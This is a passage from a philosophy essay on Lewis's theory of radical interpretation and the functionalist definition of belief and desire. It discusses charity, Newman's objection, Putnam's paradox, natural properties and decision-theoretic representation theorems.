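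The *rationalization principle* is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, we should ascribe attitudes that make raising it a good idea. Lewis hoped to state this using decision theory: of all the ways Karl could behave at a given time, the one he chooses should have the highest expected utility according to the credences and utilities we ascribe to him. Lewis describes the behaviour physically, so P includes the fact that Karl's fingers move along a certain path, but not the fact that he is signing a cheque, because signing a cheque requires beliefs and intentions.

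Under the *principle of charity*, we should interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. We think this is what we believe and desire ourselves, but Karl may have had misleading evidence, so it would be unfair to ascribe all our own opinions to him. Lewis suggests instead that there should be a single method of learning from experience that would lead approximately to our beliefs given our evidence and to Karl's given his. Likewise, there should be a single set of basic values that would lead approximately to our desires given our beliefs and to Karl's given his. This can only be approximate because upbringing also affects how people reason and what they value, such as whether Karl has learned to like raw eel.

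Our commuters show how the two principles work together. Suppose we know from a commuter's choices that pd is 5, where p is her credence in rain and d is how much she dislikes getting wet. Rationalization allows p = 0.5 and d = 10, but also p = 0.1 and d = 50. Now suppose that her only evidence about the weather is a forecast from which we would conclude that the chance of rain is one in ten. By charity, her credence should be about 0.1, so d is about 50. Most of us would dislike getting wet that much if we believed, as she does, that there was a manuscript in our bag, though it would otherwise be strange. Charity gives us the second equation we were missing, but only approximately. A credence of 0.12 and a d of about 42 would fit almost as well.

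The other four principles are mostly about language:

- *Truthfulness*: Karl should have the attitudes of someone who follows a convention of speaking truthfully. For example, if his word "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he should want not to say it unless there is a lion, and should expect others to do the same.
- *Generativity*: we should be able to state the meanings of his sentences by a finite and reasonably simple set of rules.
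- *Manifestation*: unless he has some reason to deceive people or keep a secret, he should normally be disposed to say what he believes.
- *Triangle*: his attitudes should be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis considered three ways to apply these principles, one of them based on Davidson's work. In this method, we begin with a charitable guess about Karl's attitudes and use it to set aside occasions when he might be lying. We then find out from his dispositions to speak which of his own sentences he believes. Next, we adjust our accounts of his beliefs and of what his sentences mean until they fit each other, and only then work out his desires from his behaviour. If the result changes our view of when he might be lying, we repeat the process. Lewis objected that this method makes no use of truthfulness, and that it uses Karl's non-linguistic behaviour to work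 out his desires but not his beliefs.

He preferred a different order:

1. Use rationalization and charity to find Karl's beliefs and desires, treating his speech as just more behaviour.
2. Use truthfulness and generativity to find what his sentences mean, given those beliefs and desires.
3. Use the triangle principle to express his beliefs and desires in his own language.

If Karl satisfies the other principles, he should satisfy the manifestation principle automatically. The remaining option is to look for attitudes and meanings that satisfy all six principles at once. Lewis thought it would be "no great defeat" if we had to do this, since his question was about what the physical facts determine, not how to investigate them. His preferred method finds beliefs and desires together in the first step, before it finds meanings.

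### Fit and humanity

In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) argues that the 1974 paper has misled many readers about Lewis's theory. In later work, Lewis divided the principles into those of *fit*, which connect the contents of mental states with their causes and effects, and those of *humanity*, which favour some contents over others.

According to a principle of fit, a state that round things typically cause when they are before someone's eyes is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. The main principle for beliefs and desires, in Elliott's reconstruction, is roughly:

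A state is a system of credences C and utilities U only if people in that state respond to any evidence e by moving to a state with credences C updated on e and the same utilities U, and then doing whatever has the highest expected utility according to those updated credences and utilities.

Lewis admitted that this was badly oversimplified. It assumes, for example, that people's basic values never change. But it includes how people *would* behave if they had different evidence, which is easy to miss in the 1974 paper. Suppose Karl is afraid of clowns but never sees one. Part of what makes it true that he fears them is that he would run away if he did.

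For this reason, Elliott rejects Hattiangadi's description of Lewis's theory, in which charity and rationalisation are two voters who rank the possible interpretations of Karl. Ms Charity considers only the evidence Karl has received and Ms Rationalisation considers only what he does, so neither considers what he would have done if he had seen a clown. Elliott thinks we should consider evidence and behaviour together, because they are parts of a single causal role.

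The principles of fit still allow perverse interpretations. Suppose Karl smells coffee, goes to the kitchen and drinks a cup. The sensible interpretation is that he wants coffee and believes the cup contains it. A perverse interpretation is that he wants mud, and has always taken the smell, look and taste of coffee to be signs of mud. These attitudes would also lead him to the kitchen. If he walks past a muddy puddle without drinking, we can say that he takes it to be coffee, which he does not want. If he tells us he is drinking coffee, we can say that "coffee" is his word for mud. More evidence does not rule out such interpretations, because we can attribute to Karl whatever strange assumptions would explain his response to it.

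The principles of humanity rule this out by limiting what people can want and what they find plausible. Lewis thought that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". He also thought there were limits on what people find credible before they have any evidence, so we should not suppose that Karl has always associated the smell of coffee with mud. (A further limit, on gerrymandered contents, depends on Lewis's theory of natural properties.) Elliott thinks that fit matters more, and that humanity serves mainly to decide between interpretations that fit equally well.

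Elliott also denies that Lewis wanted us to make people out to be as rational as possible. Suppose Pia believes it will rain, wants to stay dry, and leaves her umbrella at home because she is distracted. She would seem more rational if we supposed that she secretly wanted to get wet, but this would be a worse interpretation. According to common sense, people are rational enough to be intelligible, but they sometimes forget things.

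### Karl as a member of a kind

The 1974 paper considers Karl by himself. Lewis later decided that this was a mistake, in a postscript in *Philosophical Papers* (1983). He compared Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator. In calculators of a certain model, a particular hardware state counts as storing a certain number in register 17 because of the state's usual causes and effects. One calculator has a defect that gives the state different effects. If we studied only this calculator, we would have no reason to say that the state stores the number. We say so because that is what the state does in calculators of that model.

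Similarly, Karl might believe that he is a fool and want to be famous, even though nobody could tell this from how his own states cause him to behave. It is enough that he is in two states which, in people generally, are best interpreted as that belief and that desire. So we need a general scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states. The best scheme is the one that most fully satisfies the principles overall, for Karl, for other members of his kind and for some of the ways they might have been. Karl's attitudes are whatever this scheme assigns to him, even if it satisfies the principles less well for him than for most.

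Lewis acknowledged that this view has an odd consequence. Whether Karl wants to be famous depends partly on what goes on in other people, though it seems to be a fact about Karl. Lewis considered the view a compromise, since the state is inside Karl and only its counting as a desire for fame depends on others. It may also be unclear which kind to use, since Karl belongs to many kinds, some broader than others.

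Elliott thinks the postscript shows how far Lewis's view was from Davidson's. Lewis identified beliefs and desires with inner states that cause behaviour. He later said that in 1974 he had conceded too much to Davidson by writing as if we could read Karl's attitudes directly from his behaviour and evidence.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's theory is closer to the view Lewis rejected. Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature and what the thing is made of, as when we predict the movement of a planet. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and needs, and predict it will act accordingly.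 This is the most practical way to predict the moves of a good chess computer, whose design and physical workings are too complicated to follow.

According to Dennett, something has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour in this way, and it has whichever beliefs the most predictive interpretation assigns to it. Byrne finds hints in Dennett's early work that beliefs and desires are only convenient fictions. But Dennett later argued that the patterns we pick out from the intentional stance are real patterns in behaviour. For example, Pia might take her own umbrella, borrow one from a neighbour, or turn back at the corner to fetch one. These movements are physically very different, but we can predict that she will make one of them if we know she expects rain and wants to stay dry.

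### Whether there is one right interpretation

Davidson accepted that two interpretations can be equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia describes his example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". We can say that she means green by "blue" and has true beliefs about emeralds, or that she means blue and has false ones. Davidson thought we could choose either as long as we were consistent, just as we can measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. He did not think having this choice made meaning any less real than temperature.

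The comparison with temperature works well for some of Davidson's other cases. We could take "Rome" to refer to an area a hundred miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas a hundred miles south of Italian cities, and the same sentences would still be true. The comparison works less well for emeralds, because what the speaker says about the emerald is true on one interpretation and false on the other, whereas converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never makes a correct temperature reading incorrect.

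Dennett also expects that two interpretations will sometimes predict an agent's behaviour equally well, and he thinks there may then be no further fact about which is true. He allows that one sometimes turns out substantially better in the end, but warns, "don't count on it".

Lewis was more optimistic. He did not believe that two very different sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If anyone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He did accept that two grammars could fit Karl's language equally well, and that there may be several equally good compromises if Karl does not satisfy the principles perfectly. For example, a compulsive thief may be so confused that there is no definite answer to what he wants.

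Lewis called this a credo, and it is hard to see what could refute it, since he would treat any counterexample as a reason to look for another principle. But any principle he added would have to be part of the common-sense theory that everyone already uses, and that theory might not contain one that breaks the tie.

In the postscript, Lewis also deals with ties differently than in his method for defining theoretical terms. By that method, if two lists of things fit a theory equally well, its terms name nothing. In the postscript, if the best schemes of interpretation conflict, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate only where the schemes conflict. This is surely the better rule for beliefs and desires, since it would be absurd to conclude that Karl has no beliefs at all because two interpretations differ on whether he expects rain.

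### The interpreter's own beliefs

If having a belief is a matter of being interpretable as having it, we seem to need an interpreter, and interpreters have beliefs. Byrne discusses this using the following formula, which he thinks captures the spirit of Davidson's and Dennett's views:

Someone believes that p if and only if an appropriately informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute to them the belief that p.

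To attribute a belief to someone is to judge that they have it, so both sides of Byrne's formula involve facts about belief. Byrne compares the formula with the claim that something is morally good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it to be good. Claims like this can be true, and we may even know them by reflection alone. But Byrne denies that his formula explains what it is to have a belief, because it presupposes facts about what the Interpreter believes.

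Ramsification would not help if this formula were the whole theory. Suppose we replace belief with a variable for a relation between people and propositions. The formula is then true of a relation that nobody has to any proposition, since nobody "believes" that p and no Interpreter "believes" that they do. To rule this out, we would have to add to the theory what causes beliefs and what they lead people to do.

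Byrne raises a related dilemma about mistakes. As Curry (2021) explains it in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, if what people believe depends on an ideal interpreter, we lose touch with how people really interpret one another, but if it depends on ordinary people's judgements, nobody can be wrong about what anyone believes. Curry answers that attitudes depend on an interpreter's *model* of what a person with the attitude is like, not on the interpreter's judgement that somebody fits it. For example, George pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his boss, Nadia. She judges that he believes eating meat is wrong, but she is mistaken, because in her own model someone with this belief avoids meat even when alone, and George does not.

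This explains how interpreters can make mistakes, but it does not remove the circularity. Curry requires some actual interpreter to have a working conception of what believers are like, and having such a conception seems to be as much a mental state as having a belief.

Lewis's theory does not need an interpreter. Lewis describes a "mighty knower" who works out Karl's attitudes from P, but only to dramatise the question of which attitudes the physical facts determine. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 have the solution x = 6 and y = 4 whether or not anyone solves them. Similarly, one assignment of beliefs and desires can satisfy the principles best even if nobody interprets Karl. Byrne says Lewis is "certainly not an interpretivist" for this reason.

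We can therefore read Lewis's principles as the theory that we need for a joint definition. He says in the 1974 paper that our theory of persons implicitly defines belief, desire and meaning, and that he thinks we could make the definitions explicit by the method he had already published. Elliott sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. State the principles of fit and humanity.
2. Use Ramsey's, Carnap's and Lewis's method to turn them into a joint definition that contains no mental words.
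3. Find the physical states that come closest to fitting the definition in Karl's kind, provided they come close enough.
4. See which of these states Karl is in.

Elliott uses this to answer a further charge of circularity from Hattiangadi, Orri Stefánsson and others. The principles mention Karl's evidence and options, which may depend on his beliefs. For example, what he sees may depend on what he expects to see, and he will not consider doing something he believes is impossible. Elliott replies that we do not have to work out Karl's experiences and options first. We can give them their own variables and define them together with his beliefs and desires.

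This also helps with an awkward case that Robert Williams describes. Suppose we interpret Karl as always being certain that he has only one option, which is whatever he in fact does. Then everything he does is trivially the best of his options, and rationalization cannot count against the interpretation. But it is not reasonable to be so certain of this after a normal life, so the principles about evidence and reasonable belief count against the interpretation.

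Charity, as Lewis stated it in 1974, causes more trouble for the definition. It compares Karl's beliefs and desires with *ours*, so when we replace mental words with variables, we have to replace them in our own case too. Charity then requires only that Karl's states resemble ours in certain ways. We could satisfy it by giving everyone, including Karl, the same perverse interpretation, on which we all want mud and mistake coffee for it, because his states would still resemble ours.

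To exclude this interpretation, the theory has to include claims about what people want, such as that nobody has a basic craving for mud. The principles of humanity can do this without mentioning any interpreter's beliefs, because "mud" is not a mental word. But we would need many such principles, and Lewis gave only a few examples. He called his proposal "not analyses, but a recipe for analyses".

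## Whether the joint definition says enough

Lewis's method avoids the circle by replacing every mental word in a theory with a variable, but each replacement removes information. We learn almost nothing about Pia from "Pia is in some state x" unless the rest of the theory limits what x can be. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to Bertrand Russell which suggests the rest of the theory may limit x very little.

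### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell held that we know the qualities of our own experiences but only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explains that two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two things stand in the first system's relation exactly when their partners stand in the second's. For example, we could map a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone.

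If we know only the structure of the unperceived world, we can say only that *some* relation gives it that structure. Newman pointed out that this is true of any collection with the right number of things.

Suppose we claim that, among a teapot, a shoe, a spoon and the Moon, some relation holds between one of them and each of the other three, but between no other two. In the logic Russell used, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so the pairs teapot–shoe, teapot–spoon and teapot–Moon make the claim true. Four objects form six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose which pairs are related, and we can know that a relation exists for every choice without knowing anything about the objects.

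We might object that a mere list of pairs is not a real relation. Newman replied that a real one with the same structure is easy to find. He called his four things a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" holds between a and each of the other three, and between no other two. This relation is real, though trivial. Russell would therefore have to say that the world's structure comes from an *important* relation. Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic quality of the world, especially when all we know about the relations is which things they connect. He concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation between unperceived events, which Newman called "causal proximity".

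### What a Ramsey sentence requires

A Ramsey sentence also states that some things and relations of a certain kind exist, so it seems open to the same objection. In *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, Jeffrey Ketland (2013) explains that a Ramsey sentence also requires the observable facts to be right, so it is a mistake to report the objection, as philosophers sometimes do, as showing that the sentence is only a claim about how many things there are.

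Suppose we divide the world into observable things and hidden things. We keep the words for observable things and their relations to one another, and replace all other words with variables that can stand for any set of things or pairs. A model of the theory is any collection of things and relations, perhaps made up of numbers, in which the theory is true. Ketland showed that the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that matches the observable facts and contains as many hidden things as the world does.

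The proof uses the same idea as the teapot example. If there is such a model, it has as many hidden things as the world does, so we can pair them off. We then define a new relation that holds between real things exactly when the old one holds between their partners in the model. Any set of pairs counts as a relation, so the new relation exists, and the theory is true of the real things under it. Conversely, if the Ramsey sentence is true, the world itself provides a model of the right kind.

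A theory of atoms, for example, would then imply only that observable things behave as if there were atoms, and that there are enough hidden things. Ketland concludes that anyone who identifies a theory's factual content with its Ramsey sentence comes very close to Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, on which accepting a theory means believing only that it has a model that fits the observable facts. He adds that results like his depend on exactly how we divide the vocabulary.

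### The charge of disguised behaviourism

A critic of functionalism can apply this theorem to the mind by treating stimuli and behaviour as observable and mental states as hidden. Functionalism then seems to reduce to a claim about which behaviour follows which stimuli and how many mental states there are. This would be embarrassing for functionalists, who thought they had improved on behaviourism, because their theory would add only a claim about the number of mental states.

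The umbrella theory shows how the collapse would happen. In it, dark clouds cause x, a past chill causes y, and x and y together cause Pia to take an umbrella. Suppose we replace "cause" with a variable as well. The theory now requires only that clouds stand in *some* relation to x, that the chill stands in the same relation to y, and that some further relation connects x and y with umbrella-taking. Pia's left and right shoes satisfy this, because we can choose relations that consist of exactly the combinations we need.

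Critics can also argue against Lewis's modified Ramsey sentence, which requires exactly one realization, by induction on the length of the theory. They begin with a theory that has one stimulus (a pinprick), one response (saying "ouch") and one state connected with both. Theories of pain, of discomfort and of nerves in the skin can all have this form, so they share a Ramsey sentence. The critics conclude that the sentence can contain only what these theories have in common, which is the pinprick, the "ouch" and the existence of one state somehow related to both. If we add another stimulus, response or state, many theories still share the resulting Ramsey sentence, so the conclusion extends to theories of any length.

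This argument is informal. It also overlooks that the theories of pain and of nerves are both about something that a pinprick *causes* and that *causes* people to say "ouch". This claim about what happens between the stimulus and the response is lost only if we read "causes" as "is somehow related to".

If we read it that way, the result for Lewis would be worse than behaviourism. Pia's shoes would fit the theory, and so would her gloves. The theory would have many realizations, so Lewis's modified Ramsey sentence would be false, and by his rule "belief" and "desire" would name nothing.

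The objection therefore depends on replacing "causes" with a variable. To apply the theorem to functionalism, critics have to replace both the words for mental states and the *mixed* words, which connect mental states with stimuli and behaviour. They can defend their division of the vocabulary by pointing out that few words apply to both mental and physical things. A thought, for instance, is not red in the way a rose is. But "causes" is the word Lewis most needs to keep, even if it is the only mixed word in the theory.

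### Keeping the meaning of "causes"

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis had already answered a similar argument, John Winnie's 1967 proof that no scientific theory can have a unique realization. Winnie allowed O-terms to apply differently to unobservable things in different realizations, as long as they applied to observable things in the usual way.

Suppose N₁ and N₂, the two brain states we identified as Pia's belief and desire, realize the umbrella theory. If we could reinterpret "causes" as Winnie allowed, we could say that dark clouds "cause" some unrelated state of her liver, and that this state and N₂ together "cause" her to take her umbrella. The liver state and N₂ would then also realize the theory.

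Lewis replied that O-terms keep their ordinary meanings even when we apply them to hidden things. If so, Winnie's proof threatens only theories with no mixed O-terms, and Lewis thought such terms were everywhere.

His reply is convincing for "causes". Someone who says that a loose wire inside the wall caused the lights to go out uses the word in the same sense as someone who says that a kick caused a ball to move. Philosophers disagree about how to analyse causation, but Lewis required only that we understand the O-terms.

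If "causes" keeps its meaning, Pia's shoes and liver no longer fit the theory, because dark clouds cause nothing relevant in them. The Ramsey sentence also describes what causes her behaviour, not just the behaviour itself. Suppose an operator in another building watched the sky through a camera and moved Pia's limbs by radio. She might behave exactly as she does now, but the theory would be false of her, because no two of her states would combine to produce the behaviour.

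"Causes" less obviously excludes *gerrymandered* states, which combine unrelated conditions. One example is the state of either being in N₁ or wearing a crown. Pia never wears a crown, so she is in this state exactly when she is in N₁. If clouds also cause this state, and it also helps cause her to take an umbrella, the theory has a second realization. We could invent as many of these states as we liked.

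Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gives a reason to deny that role properties, such as having *whatever property plays the role of heat*, cause anything. Butter melts in a hot skillet because the skillet's molecules are moving rapidly. Heat is whatever plays a certain causal role, and in our world molecular motion plays it. Lewis thought it would be a verbal trick to count the skillet's having the role property as a further cause of the melting. This would have to be a separate event, because in a world where a fluid played the role of heat, it would require the fluid instead of moving molecules. He denied that there is any such event, because the property is too *unnatural*. Very different things could have it, and whether a skillet has it depends partly on what happens elsewhere in the world.

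The instances of a natural property really resemble each other. The cheese-crown state is unnatural because a person could be in it either by having a certain kind of brain activity or by wearing a certain kind of hat. Lewis's reasoning also counts against functionalists who identify a belief with the property of having some state or other that fills a role, because that property is too much like having whatever plays the role of heat.

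If Lewis is right, "causes" excludes gerrymandered states only because some properties are more natural than others. The definition of belief does not have to mention naturalness, since someone can understand "causes" without knowing what makes a property able to cause things. But the causal reply to Newman's objection still relies on a distinction much like the one Newman rejected between important and trivial relations.

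### Putnam's argument and natural properties

Lewis's defence of "causes" assumes that the word already has a meaning. Putnam asked how any word gets a meaning, and Lewis (1984) reconstructs his argument in *Putnam's Paradox*. The detective could introduce "X", "Y" and "Z" because his listeners understood the rest of the story. Suppose we try to explain the meaning of our whole language this way, treating every non-logical word as a T-term. Our words would then mean whatever makes our total theory of the world true. Lewis calls this *global descriptivism*.

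Now there are no O-terms left to stop Newman's argument, so any consistent theory comes true under some interpretation, provided that the world contains enough things. So even a theory that met every scientific standard could not be false, except perhaps about how many things there are. Putnam accepted this. Lewis found it incredible, and concluded that something besides our theories must help to determine what words mean.

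One suggestion is that words must have the right causal connections to the things they name. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". We can add the sentence "words have causal connections to the things they name" to our total theory, and then reinterpret "causal connections" along with everything else. Lewis replied that words must actually have such connections, and that it isn't enough for the sentence to come out true on some interpretation. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, criticises much of Lewis's theory but finds this reply wholly persuasive. Any explanation of how words have meaning must use words, so Putnam's move would defeat every such explanation.

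The same reply works for the definition of belief. A critic who says that "causes" is just another word in need of interpretation is asking how any word can have a meaning, which is a different question from whether we can use "causes" to define "belief".

Lewis's view of how words get their meanings does not make the joint definition circular. He thought that the words of a public language get their meanings from conventions, which depend on what speakers believe and want. Wolfgang Schwarz (2005), in *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms*, argues that this was Lewis's general theory of meaning, and that Lewis used joint definition only where some words already had meanings. So we would define "belief" using "causes", a word that means what it does because of people's beliefs. But a child can learn what "causes" means without knowing *why* it means that, and can then use it to learn "belief".

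To solve Putnam's problem, Lewis proposed that natural properties are more *eligible* than others to be what our words name. He took the idea from G. H. Merrill, who had suggested it to Putnam's opponents without accepting it himself. The class of silver things, for example, is more eligible than the class of green things, which is far more eligible than a random collection. The correct interpretation of a language best balances making our theory true against assigning natural properties to its words. Few sets of things are at all natural, so a consistent theory is no longer guaranteed to be true.

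The distinction between natural properties and the rest is a further assumption. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes it as more or less primitive, meaning that Lewis did not define it in other terms. Lewis argued that we need it anyway, to explain causation and to make sense of physicists' claim to discover especially natural properties such as mass and charge. Some philosophers disagree, and *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes ways to revise Lewis's accounts, including his account of reference, so that they do not require perfectly natural properties.

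Newman's complaint about importance has less force against Lewis than against Russell. Newman objected that we cannot compare the importance of relations when all we know is which things they connect. This was a serious problem for Russell, who was trying to say what we can know about the unperceived world. Lewis needs some properties to be more natural than others, but we do not have to know which ones before our words can name them.

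*Ramsey equivalence* (2017) makes a different criticism, arguing that a Ramsey sentence is a poor account of a theory's structure even if we restrict its variables. If it were a good account, two theories would have the same structure just when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent, which the paper argues is implausible. The criticism matters to philosophers who think we learn only about structure from science. Functionalists can ignore it if their Ramsey sentence picks out the states that we call beliefs and desires.

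### Whether naturalness favours the right attitudes

Even if we know which of Pia's states are beliefs and which are desires, we still have to work out what they are about. In *New Work*, Lewis shows that Putnam's problem arises here too. Suppose two possible worlds are alike in the evidence Pia receives and in everything she does, but the places she never sees are ordinary in one and horrible in the other.

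On a sensible interpretation, she thinks the ordinary world is nine times as likely as the horrible one. It has a utility of 10 for her, and the horrible world has a utility of −50. If she knew that one of the two was actual, the expected utility would be:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

If we swap the numbers, the horrible world gets the larger share of her credence and a utility of 10, and the ordinary world gets the smaller share and a utility of −50. The expected utility is still 4. Nothing Pia could learn or do would distinguish the two worlds, so every act has the same expected utility as before, whatever her evidence. But on this interpretation she is fairly confident that the places she never sees are horrible, and she prefers them to be.

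Keeping "causes" fixed does not rule this out. Both interpretations give Pia's states the same causes and effects, and differ only in the contents they assign to those states. Lewis therefore relied on his principles of charity, some of which appeal to naturalness. For example, we should interpret people as expecting emeralds to be green, not *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Likewise, we should interpret people as wanting a long life, not as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday.

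Stalnaker objects that it is unclear how naturalness applies to beliefs and desires. When we interpret a language, we can require its predicates to name natural properties, but someone's behaviour has no predicates. He considers allowing only those beliefs that somebody could express in a language whose predicates name natural properties, but he thinks this would exclude too little, because we could still explain almost any behaviour by almost any beliefs if we adjusted the desires to match.

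The two commuters illustrate this, since they make the same choice with different credences and utilities. Rain and getting wet are equally natural on both assignments, so naturalness gives us no reason to prefer either. It also does not help much with the man who seems to want coffee but might want mud, because mud is not obviously less natural than coffee.

Schwarz's (2004) account of Lewis's view in *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints* answers part of this objection. Lewis applied naturalness directly to the contents of attitudes, so we can prefer "emeralds are green" to "emeralds are grue" as the content of a belief without supposing that the believer has sentences in the brain. Naturalness is only one of many constraints, and most of the others are causal, such as the principle that an intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. *The Role of Naturalness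 in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* similarly argues that naturalness matters to Lewis's theory of meaning only because it matters to his theory of rationality. But none of this helps with the commuters, whose attitudes satisfy the causal constraints equally well.

Schwarz also doubts that much indeterminacy would remain if we considered everyone who could be in the same state. Someone who expected emeralds to be green would eventually behave differently from someone who expected them to be grue. This seems right about emeralds, but it is less clear that it helps with the horrible places. Everyone has some places they will never see, so we could make the same exchange for each person.

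Stalnaker also objects that global descriptivism makes the content of each belief depend on all the others. If a person's total theory determines what every word in it means, then even a small change of mind changes the meanings of nearly all the person's words. Two people who disagreed about anything would disagree about almost everything. Stalnaker contrasts this with a map of Melbourne, where exchanging two suburbs changes only some of what the map represents.

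This is a good objection to using global descriptivism as a theory of what people believe, but it does not apply to the joint definition of belief and desire. That definition uses the common-sense psychology that everyone shares, which does not change when Pia learns that her bus is late. According to Schwarz, Lewis never used global descriptivism, or anything like it, to explain the contents of mental states.

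Stalnaker's own solution is to include more causal connections with the environment in our account of rationality. For example, we should interpret perceptual beliefs as mostly true beliefs about the believer's surroundings. The clause about dark clouds did something similar for Pia's belief about rain. Such connections would limit which beliefs we could attribute to her, and so which desires would explain her behaviour.

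### What remains of the answer to circularity

Suppose first that the replies fail, and we have to replace "causes" with a variable. The definitions of belief and desire would still contain no mental words, so they would not be circular, but they would be almost empty. By Lewis's rule, "belief" and "desire" would name nothing, and by Carnap's they would name an arbitrary pair of things that fit the theory. This would be little help to behaviourists like Hempel, who wanted to translate each psychological statement separately. The Ramsey sentence would be one long claim about behaviour, and no part of it would translate "Pia believes that it will rain".

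If "causes" keeps its meaning but no property is more natural than any other, the outcome depends on what causation is. If Lewis is right that causes must be fairly natural, we lose our reason for excluding the cheese-crown state, and the theory has too many realizations. Someone who thinks causation does not depend on naturalness could still identify N₁ as Pia's belief and N₂ as her desire, but would find it harder to explain why her belief is about ordinary rain and not some gerrymandered alternative.

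If both replies succeed, functionalists have answered Harman. They can define belief and desire together without using either word, and in doing so make a substantial claim about the states that cause our behaviour. Their definition can also rule out bizarre interpretations, such as that people expect emeralds to be grue. But it may not settle whether a commuter with an umbrella expects rain or just hates getting wet, because both attitudes are natural.

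## Whether choices single out one pair of beliefs and desires

The two commuters are hard to tell apart because we have considered only a few of their choices. If we knew what a commuter would choose in every possible situation, perhaps only one set of credences and utilities would fit. Decision theorists have proved many theorems that seem to show this. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, mentions a 1981 survey that already covered 28 of them.

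These *representation theorems* begin with axioms about preference. One common axiom is transitivity: someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. According to a typical theorem, if a person's preferences obey all the axioms, there is a pair of credences and utilities that ranks the options by expected utility just as the person does, and no other pair does so. (As in Ramsey's method, the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary.) Only the claim that no other pair fits would help with the commuters, but it depends on what we count as another pair.

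### Savage and money on a dry day

The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known theorem of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He distinguished *states*, which the agent cannot control, from *outcomes*, which the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Taking an umbrella, for example, has one outcome if it rains and another if it does not.

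Suppose Pia is indifferent between two tickets, one that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £10 if it stays dry. We would naturally conclude that her credence in rain is 0.5. If £10 is worth 10 units of utility to her, each ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

But perhaps her credence in rain is 0.8, and she values money more on dry days, when she can go out and spend it. If £10 is worth 6.25 units to her when it rains and 25 when it is dry, then the rain ticket is worth 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 and the dry ticket is worth 0.2 × 25 = 5, so she is still indifferent between them.

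We can do the same for any agent. Let P(s) be the agent's credence in state s, and let U(s, o) be the utility of outcome o in that state. Choose any other credences Q that give zero to the same states as P, and replace the utilities with

U*(s, o) = U(s, o) × P(s) / Q(s).

If a(s) is the outcome of act a in state s, the new expected utility of the act is

Σ Q(s) × U*(s, a(s)) = Σ Q(s) × U(s, a(s)) × P(s) / Q(s) = Σ P(s) × U(s, a(s)),

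where we add up over all the states with credence above zero. Q(s) cancels, so every act has the same expected utility as before. No choice between acts can distinguish the two pairs, and we could have picked almost any credences for Q.

Savage's theorem gives a unique answer because he considers only *state-independent* utilities, on which an outcome is worth the same in every state. His axioms require that preferences between outcomes not reverse from one state to another, but Pia meets this requirement, since she prefers £10 to nothing whatever the weather. Her preferences are exactly those of someone with credence 0.5 who values money equally in both states. If that person obeys Savage's axioms, so does Pia, and the theorem assigns her a credence of 0.5 when her credence is really 0.8. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point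 out that the standard theorems misdescribe anyone whose utilities depend on the state, as most people's arguably do.

We might restore state-independence by describing outcomes more fully. "£10 to spend on a dry day" is a different outcome from "£10 to spend on a wet day", and each could have a fixed value. But Savage also assumes that the agent has preferences over every function from states to outcomes. These include *constant acts*, which have the same outcome in every state. Pia would therefore need preferences about an act that gives her £10 to spend on a dry day even if it rains.

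Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have since proved a version that needs only two constant acts. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even two is too many. Someone who believes a meteorite might soon kill everyone would need a preference about an act with the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Elliott replies that constant acts are less of a problem for an agent who cares about very little, because we can then describe the outcomes in less detail. But most people care about many things, so we have to describe their outcomes in more detail.

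### Jeffrey, Bolker and a driving test

Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by giving up the distinction between states, acts and outcomes. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), an agent has preferences about propositions, and we can think of a proposition's value as how good it would be to learn that it is true. This value is an average of the values of the different ways the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each is, given that the proposition is true. A proposition that is certain, such as "either it will rain or it won't", has a value of 0 because it is no news.

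Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. It requires less of the agent than Savage's, but it leaves more than one pair of credences and values. If credences P and values V fit someone's preferences, so do

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cV(X))

V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X)),

where c is any number that makes 1 + cV(X) positive for every proposition X. (We can also multiply all the values by a positive number, which only changes the unit.)

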